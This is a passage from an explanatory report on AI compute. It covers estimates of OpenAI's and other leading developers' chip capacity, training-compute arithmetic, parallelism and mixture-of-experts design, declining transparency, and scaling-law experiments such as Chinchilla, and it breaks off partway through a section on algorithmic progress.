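OpenAI's power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 increase is uncertain because OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. Power could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and from 0.55 to 0.65 gigawatts a year later, so it could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3. For 2025, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.8 to 3.5.

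To estimate compute from a power figure, researchers first have to decide whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or also includes cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent chance to the narrower meaning, which is the usual one in the industry. Under the broader meaning, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

The researchers also need to know which chips used the power. OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia and typically rented under contracts lasting several years, so they assume that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's recent sales. They then estimate the power for each chip, including its share of the server and the network. This comes to about 1,453 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100e. The compute that one megawatt supports is then:

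H100e per megawatt = 1,000,000 ÷ watts per chip × H100e per chip

This gives about 690 H100e per megawatt for the H100 and 1,210 for the GB200. For the end of 2025, the model has about three chips of the H100's generation for every two newer Blackwells, which averages about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model also includes some older A100s, which provide less compute per watt, and makes small adjustments to the power figure. Its middle estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

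Epoch AI checked the estimate from power against OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, which press reports put at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of 2025 by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the estimate from power.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when estimates of OpenAI's compute are 384,000 H100e based on power and 506,000 based on spending. The growth in its compute during 2025 is therefore less certain than the total at the end of that year. That growth was 4.5-fold based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending.

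According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the power method gives a roughly 17-fold rise in compute, from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later. Power rose 9.5-fold over the same period, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest of the increase.

### The five largest developers

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for the five developers that probably had the most compute. The figures are in H100e, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

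| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth of the middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 5.7-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 4.0-fold |
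| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | 3.1-fold |

The interval for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because its parent, SpaceX, has had to describe its data centres to investors. Almost all the compute was in the two Colossus sites, which together had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The uncertainty is mostly about whether another batch of chips began operating before the end of the year. Epoch AI's launch article gave a slightly lower figure of 615,000.

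The Anthropic estimate has a weaker basis. It starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look small. About half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less compute per watt than Anthropic's other hardware.

Anthropic's reported compute spending in 2025 also doesn't fit the memo neatly. It was $6.8 billion, or 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but according to the memo Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's New Carlisle campus provides an independent check. Its 470,000 H100e were almost certainly all for Anthropic, which also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million H100e is plausible.

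DeepMind may have had as much compute for research as OpenAI in 2025. Alphabet's accounts list $16.8 billion that year for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI's research and development expenses were about $19 billion. Google's own chips also cost it less than rented ones. But the Alphabet figure includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, so it does little to narrow the range of estimates for DeepMind's compute.

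These positions can change quickly because developers rent compute from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The contract moved this compute from one developer to another without increasing the global chip supply.

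According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an average increase of about fourfold a year. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026. Some of the recent increase reflects higher rental prices, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate for Colossus. Anthropic's compute has therefore probably grown less than its spending in 2026.

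### Why most AI compute went elsewhere

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, between 20 and 30 per cent of the 12 million to 16 million then running worldwide. With DeepMind and Meta's laboratory included, the table's middle estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the higher worldwide figure and about half of the lower one.

Nobody has a full account of the rest. Some of it belonged to Google and Meta but served their other businesses. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spent on Instagram videos. Advertising turns that time into revenue, so moving chips to frontier research reduces revenue almost immediately. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used some of the remainder. Models for images, biology and robotics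 also need AI chips.

The three developers also lacked the money to rent much more compute. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, less than its compute bill. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain how it could take over an entire data centre that spring. Developers that have the money may still have to wait, because other customers have reserved much of the existing capacity under long contracts.

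### Experiments, final runs and inference

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, half of its total compute spending. The rest paid for inference for its roughly one billion users. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development.

In 2024 OpenAI used only a minority of its research compute for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to basic research, generating synthetic training data, and smaller runs to test how a design behaves as it grows.

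Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI. Both disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares. They had also published most of their models, so Epoch AI could estimate the cost of the final runs and compare it with the total.

If final training runs also took less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they took less than a quarter of its total compute. In that case, OpenAI could have made its training runs much larger without renting more chips, by cutting back on experiments or on service to users.

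### Reconciling the growth rates

Capex has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2023, chip sales about 2.5-fold, and the compute of leading developers about fourfold. These rates are compatible. The first two differ because each dollar buys more compute every year:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, the same as the growth in chip sales since 2024.

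The match is less exact than it looks. With the longer-run improvement of about 30 per cent a year, which Epoch AI also cites, the calculation would give 2.2. It also assumes that AI chips make up a constant share of capex. If their share rose, as it probably did in 2023, compute purchases would grow faster than the formula predicts.

The two sides are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI's price estimates affect both its chip counts and its figures for performance per dollar. If it assumed that prices fell faster than they did, it would overstate the growth in both. Company accounts provide a more independent test, and those of the largest seller and the largest buyers support a similar pace of spending growth. After a jump in 2023, Nvidia's AI sales grew by about 70 per cent a year, close to the rate in the hyperscalers' filings.

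Leading developers grew faster than supply because their share of it rose. Their compute is a stock, so the right comparison is with the world's stock, which grew 2.9-fold in 2025:

growth in a developer's compute = growth in the world's compute × growth in the developer's share

OpenAI used the equivalent of 5.6 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2024, and 8.7 per cent a year later. Its share rose almost 1.6-fold while the total grew 2.9-fold, which implies that its compute grew about 4.6-fold, close to the 4.5-fold growth in the table. The five developers' combined share rose from 21 to 31 per cent, and their compute grew 4.2-fold. Their compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while they can take a larger share from other users.

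## Records of training runs and the growth of model architectures

Two developers that use the same amount of computation for a training run can produce very different models, because one may choose a larger model and the other more training data. Outsiders can work out many of these choices from published records of training runs, although developers have published less as the runs have grown.

### From a cluster to a model

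The hardware determines a run's total computation:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent utilisation when they estimate the hardware that past training runs needed.

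Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent utilisation:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The model's size and its training data give a second route to the total, as in the earlier calculation for GPT-3:

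training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, and that part becomes significant in very long texts.

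A budget of 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP could pay for a huge model that sees little text or a small one that sees a great deal. A common starting point is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that DeepMind researchers derived from controlled experiments in 2022. For a model with N parameters, the compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so:

N = √(3.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 120) ≈ 1.7 trillion parameters

The training data comes to about 34 trillion tokens. Compute grows with the square of model size, N, so 100 times as much compute supports a model only ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data.

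Training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The example run uses almost 1,100 times as much compute, and its cluster could repeat GPT-3's training in a little over two hours. The example model has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and is trained on about 113 times as many tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute would have suited a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size.

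Some developers start from the hardware. The researchers who built A.X K2 for the South Korean government's "sovereign" AI project had 512 B200 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). They calculated how many FLOP that would supply and designed a model to fit. At 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed, the budget was roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of the figure in the example.

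Memory imposes a separate limit. A common training set-up needs 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (which indicates how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, and 8 for two running averages that smooth the changes. For 1.7 trillion parameters, this training state takes up about 27 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the training state alone would fill about 340 H100s, compared with 35 for GPT-3. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate results kept for calculating the gradients.

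### Splitting the work across chips

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a model that is too large for one chip. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train on different text and average their gradients. The averaging moves a lot of data, but only once per step. Adding more copies stops helping once each step covers a great deal of text, because averaging over more text barely improves the gradient.

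Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside each layer across several chips. If eight chips share a table, each multiplies its own eighth, and they must combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. The chips combine results several times in every layer, so engineers usually keep the group inside one server or rack, where the links between chips are fastest.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a consecutive set of layers, like a stage on an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first batch of text reaches it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last batch leaves. In the simplest schedule, with p stages and m small batches in each step:

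idle share of time = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages, the chips are idle 19 per cent of the time when there are 64 small batches and 48 per cent when there are 16. If a developer adds copies of the model without putting more text into each step, each copy gets fewer small batches and its chips are idle for more of the time. This is one reason why doubling the number of chips does not halve the time a run takes. More elaborate schedules reduce the idle time but require more communication.

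Llama 3.1 405B illustrates how the methods fit together. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The model's training state is about 6.5 terabytes. If the layers are split evenly across 16 servers, and the eight chips in each server share each of its layers, one copy of the model occupies 128 chips. Each chip then holds about 51 gigabytes of training state, leaving 29 gigabytes for activations. The cluster can hold 128 such copies.

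These limits influence model design. When a language model reads a long text, it stores numbers for every earlier token and uses them to process each new one, so memory use and computation grow with the text's length. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, compresses the stored numbers in its V4 models. With a million tokens of text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10 per cent of the storage and 27 per cent of the computation per token that the earlier V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The A.X K2 team instead accepted an extra operation that slowed training by about 5 per cent because it kept the calculations stable.

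### Training in several data centres

Pilz and colleagues expect that limits on local power supply may push companies to spread training runs over several sites. Some runs have already used more than one cluster, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples.

Data parallelism suits long distances best. Suppose two sites each hold half the copies of the 1.7-trillion-parameter model. After each step, each site must send the other site one gradient per parameter, about 3.4 terabytes at 16 bits. A step of 60 million tokens takes the full cluster about 15 seconds, and a link of roughly 1.8 trillion bits per second in each direction could carry the gradients in that time. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism would add that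 delay several times in every layer, which makes it impractical between distant sites.

Developers can also let the sites work separately for many steps before combining their results. This works over a slower link but may make the training less effective. Either way, a run can use more chips than the largest data centre holds, so an inspector who counts the chips at one site could see only half of the run.

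### More parameters without more arithmetic

A dense model becomes slower and more expensive with every parameter added. A mixture of experts avoids much of this by replacing one large block of parameters in most of its layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs.

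Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, has 384 of these experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, according to *Motif 3* (2026). Of its 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion (4 per cent) are active for any one token. This is about twice the share of experts in use, because every token also passes through parts of the model where there is no choice of experts.

For a mixture of experts, the compute formula uses active parameters:

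training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Motif Technologies trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 314 billion parameters would have needed 24 times as much compute. It would probably also have been more capable, so the reduction in compute for a given level of performance is less than 24-fold.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 31 times GPT-3's total. It required more computation because it was trained on 110 times as much text, even though it uses less than a third as many parameters for each token. A model's total parameter count can therefore be a very poor guide to its training compute.

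The inactive parameters still use memory. At 16 bytes each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 26 terabytes during training, almost as much as the dense model in the earlier example. Engineers therefore use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. In every layer that has experts, the network must carry each token's numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts and bring the results back. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their chips are overloaded while others are idle, so developers adjust the router to spread the work.

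Network traffic can restrict which experts a token may use. DeepSeek's V3 limited how many servers the router could send each token to. The company removed that limit for V4, but had to redesign how it divided the model among chips to keep training efficient. It also wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating, so the chips spend less time waiting.

### The growth of training compute

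Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models, many with estimates of training compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Frontier models here are the five largest by training compute at a given time. Over the whole period the trend has risen about 10,000-fold. That would take 5.7 years at the fitted rate, which fits a record ending in late 2025 better than one ending in late 2026.

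The largest individual training runs grew more slowly. As of July 2026, the largest known to Epoch AI was the run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, or growth of 4.2-fold a year. GPT-3 was unusually large for 2020, so this comparison understates how fast compute grew across the leading group of models.

The choice of models and years also affects the rate. Epoch AI finds 4.4-fold growth a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Its earlier study of frontier models excluded two versions of AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, because most of their computation went into simulated games and they distorted the trend. Epoch AI's central estimates still all lie between about fourfold and fivefold growth a year.

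Epoch AI has also measured how much each factor in the hardware formula contributed to the growth. The analysis covers the ten largest models at each point since 2018. Because the factors multiply, each one's share in the last column is calculated from its logarithm.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
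| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Developers disclose different details for different models, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Better utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1, but only 22 models had enough data to estimate this.

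More chips were probably the largest source of growth in training compute. In the earliest case that Rahman cites, Google used 800 GPUs in 2016, a twentieth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B eight years later. Training costs rose with the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that they grew 3.5-fold a year, which implies that each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much training compute as the year before. That is close to the annual improvement in chips' performance per dollar.

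### How training outgrew the supply of chips

Nvidia's installed compute grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, less than half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. Training compute could grow faster partly because the runs became longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but developers have reasons not to extend runs much beyond nine months.

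The remaining difference must come from better utilisation or from a larger share of the world's chips:

growth in a run = growth in installed compute × growth in run length × growth in utilisation × growth in the run's share of installed compute

If the left side is 5 and the first three factors on the right are 2.3, 1.4 and 1.1, the last factor is about 1.4. At that rate, the typical frontier run's share of installed compute would grow about sevenfold over 5.7 years. This figure is rough because any error in the other four rates affects it.

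Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. The speed that runs needed grew 3.4-fold a year and the speed of the systems grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the extra capacity belonged to companies that were not training the largest models, or was used for other work. Still, the comparison suggests that chip supply was rarely the only limit on the size of the largest run.

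OpenAI's share of the world's compute has grown, but its final training runs may not have grown at the same rate, because its total compute also includes experiments and inference.

### Parameter counts from 2020 to 2026

Until 2023, new frontier models were usually much larger than the ones before. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traces the growth from 117 million parameters in OpenAI's first GPT model to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, and other published estimates are as low as about 1 trillion. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI withheld.

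The trend toward larger models then reversed. Erdil estimates from GPT-4o's speed and price that the model, released in May 2024, had only about 200 billion parameters. OpenAI served a late-2024 version at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil modelled how fast rented H200 chips could run GPT-4 and smaller versions of it, and found that a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size would match GPT-4o's speed and price. He warns that the result could easily be off by a factor of two. His estimate of 400 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess.

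Demand for inference was one cause. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, while inference takes about two. Inference therefore uses more compute than training once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. A developer that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on far more text than the 20-token rule suggests. Llama 3 70B was trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies some 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. Meta used more compute to train it than it had for Llama 2 70B, but did not make the model larger.

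Erdil gives several other causes. The 20-token rule itself favoured smaller models than the scaling laws developers had used before. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, so speed became more valuable. Another use for the compute was research. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, argued that a company should first run experiments to settle its methods and only then pay for a long run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

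Total parameter counts then rose again, at least among models with published counts, and nearly all the largest of these are mixtures of experts.

| Release | Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Source of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Developer |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Undisclosed | Outside estimate |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | about 200 billion | Undisclosed | Outside estimate |
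| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | Developer |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Undisclosed | Elon Musk |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Developer |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Developer |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model available at its release, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion parameters and GLM-5.1 at 754 billion, according to The Decoder. A few months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer for each token.

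### The models of 2026 and the gaps in the record

Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It also reports that published parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years. That figure covers only models whose developers still publish them, so frontier models may be quite different in size.

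xAI is a partial exception. Elon Musk put the planned Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, twice the size he gave for Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI's parent, SpaceX, was less specific in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing. It expected its next model to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", as quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Neither statement includes the number of active parameters or training tokens, so neither is enough to calculate the compute.

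Outsiders can still measure how a closed model behaves. In September 2026, Epoch AI timed how long several models took to begin answering as their input grew. The delay rose with the square of the input's length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so the two companies probably handle long texts differently. Researchers can use such tests to look for clues about a model's design, but not about how much compute went into its training.

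If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Anthropic had 470,000 H100e at New Carlisle at the end of 2025. On the assumptions of the earlier example, these could have delivered 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, three times Grok 4's total. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could have delivered about twice as much. It is unknown whether Anthropic carried out such a run.

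Even before 2026, estimates of the compute used to train the leading developers' models were weak. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the nine high-precision estimates was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI thought another 22 models had used less than 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule out that they had reached it.

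For some models, Epoch AI had only test scores from which to estimate compute. It fitted curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used those curves to estimate the others. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method also assumes that more compute produces higher scores, so using its estimates to test that claim would be circular.

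Transparency declined further in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose about their models, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about, and Stanford HAI also notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

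Even if developers fully disclosed parameter and token counts, compute estimates based on them would omit some training. After training V4 on general text, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists. The estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP covers none of this later training. As developers do more of it, two companies could report training compute for similar models but include quite different stages of training in their figures.

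These gaps affect the recent record far more than the long-run trend. If estimates for the latest models were all too high or all too low by a factor of 2.2, average growth over 5.7 years would be between 4.4-fold and 5.7-fold a year instead of fivefold. The same error in a comparison across a single year would turn fivefold growth into anything between 2.3-fold and 11-fold. Public records therefore support the finding that training compute grew several-fold a year after 2020, but they cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2026.

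## Controlled experiments on adding compute

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of compute from that of better data and methods. Researchers train several models on the same text with the same method and change only the amount of compute. If everything else is the same, the extra compute must have caused any improvement.

Researchers can afford hundreds of training runs only at small scale, so most of what controlled experiments imply about frontier models is extrapolation.

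### The first scaling laws

Most of the experiments measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 means that p was typically about 14 per cent.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute, when used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11%. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of the network's width to its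 depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this seems to conflict with the finding that loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. The recommendation still favors larger models because they need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. It influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

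### The Chinchilla experiments

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, which leads to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each, so that larger models saw less text. At every budget, a middle size had the lowest loss. This method and two others all indicated roughly equal growth in parameters and tokens.

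To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Since compute was equal, the gain came from using it better, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the mix of text and the way of splitting it into tokens.

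Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data on 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The DeepMind team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early.

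| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the team's other two methods and the way it trained Chinchilla. The corrected ones imply about 20. They give these predictions for the two models:

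Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 ≈ 2.000

Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

Gopher's shortage of training text hurt its performance more than any other avoidable factor. By this formula, a model with the right ratio of parameters to training text could have matched Gopher using about half the compute.

The formula also predicts diminishing returns. The predicted loss is 1.921 with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between parameters and tokens, and 1.886 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above E.

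If a developer enlarged the model but had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss could not fall below 1.892. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the model sees each token once, and that good text is often too scarce for that. Developers can repeat the text, but this helps only up to a point.

### Why the two laws disagreed

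Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed more than 900 training runs to find out why the best model sizes under the first law were so large. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, then corrected one feature of the experiment at a time. The exponent in the table describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. At 0.5, parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion.

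| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up at the start of training | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size | 0.497 |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and the warm-up is the period in which it rises to its full value. In the 2020 experiments, the warm-up was too long for small models, which needed extra text to get through it. As compute increased, this made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly and the best model size quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but correcting it made little difference.

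Other checks have left the Chinchilla rule mostly intact. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15 per cent, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count was used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual method of finding the best model size for each compute budget is biased even with noise-free data. Based on published data for Llama 3, this bias would misdirect 6.5 per cent of a 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget.

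These corrections changed the advice on how to allocate compute, but not the finding that more compute lowers the loss. They also show that small flaws in small experiments can change the slope of a scaling law, and that the error grows when researchers extrapolate.

### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

Researchers often measure the gain from a better method by the compute it saves, so a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. A statistical study of published language models had estimated the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain experimentally.

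The researchers started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components, such as the training algorithm and the method for tracking word order, with older versions one at a time. Most of the newer components had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, cut compute 7.9-fold at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

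The next step was to train each design at many sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the researchers fitted these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, a better result, it needed 29 times as much. Comparing the compute that each curve needs for the same loss gives the general rule:

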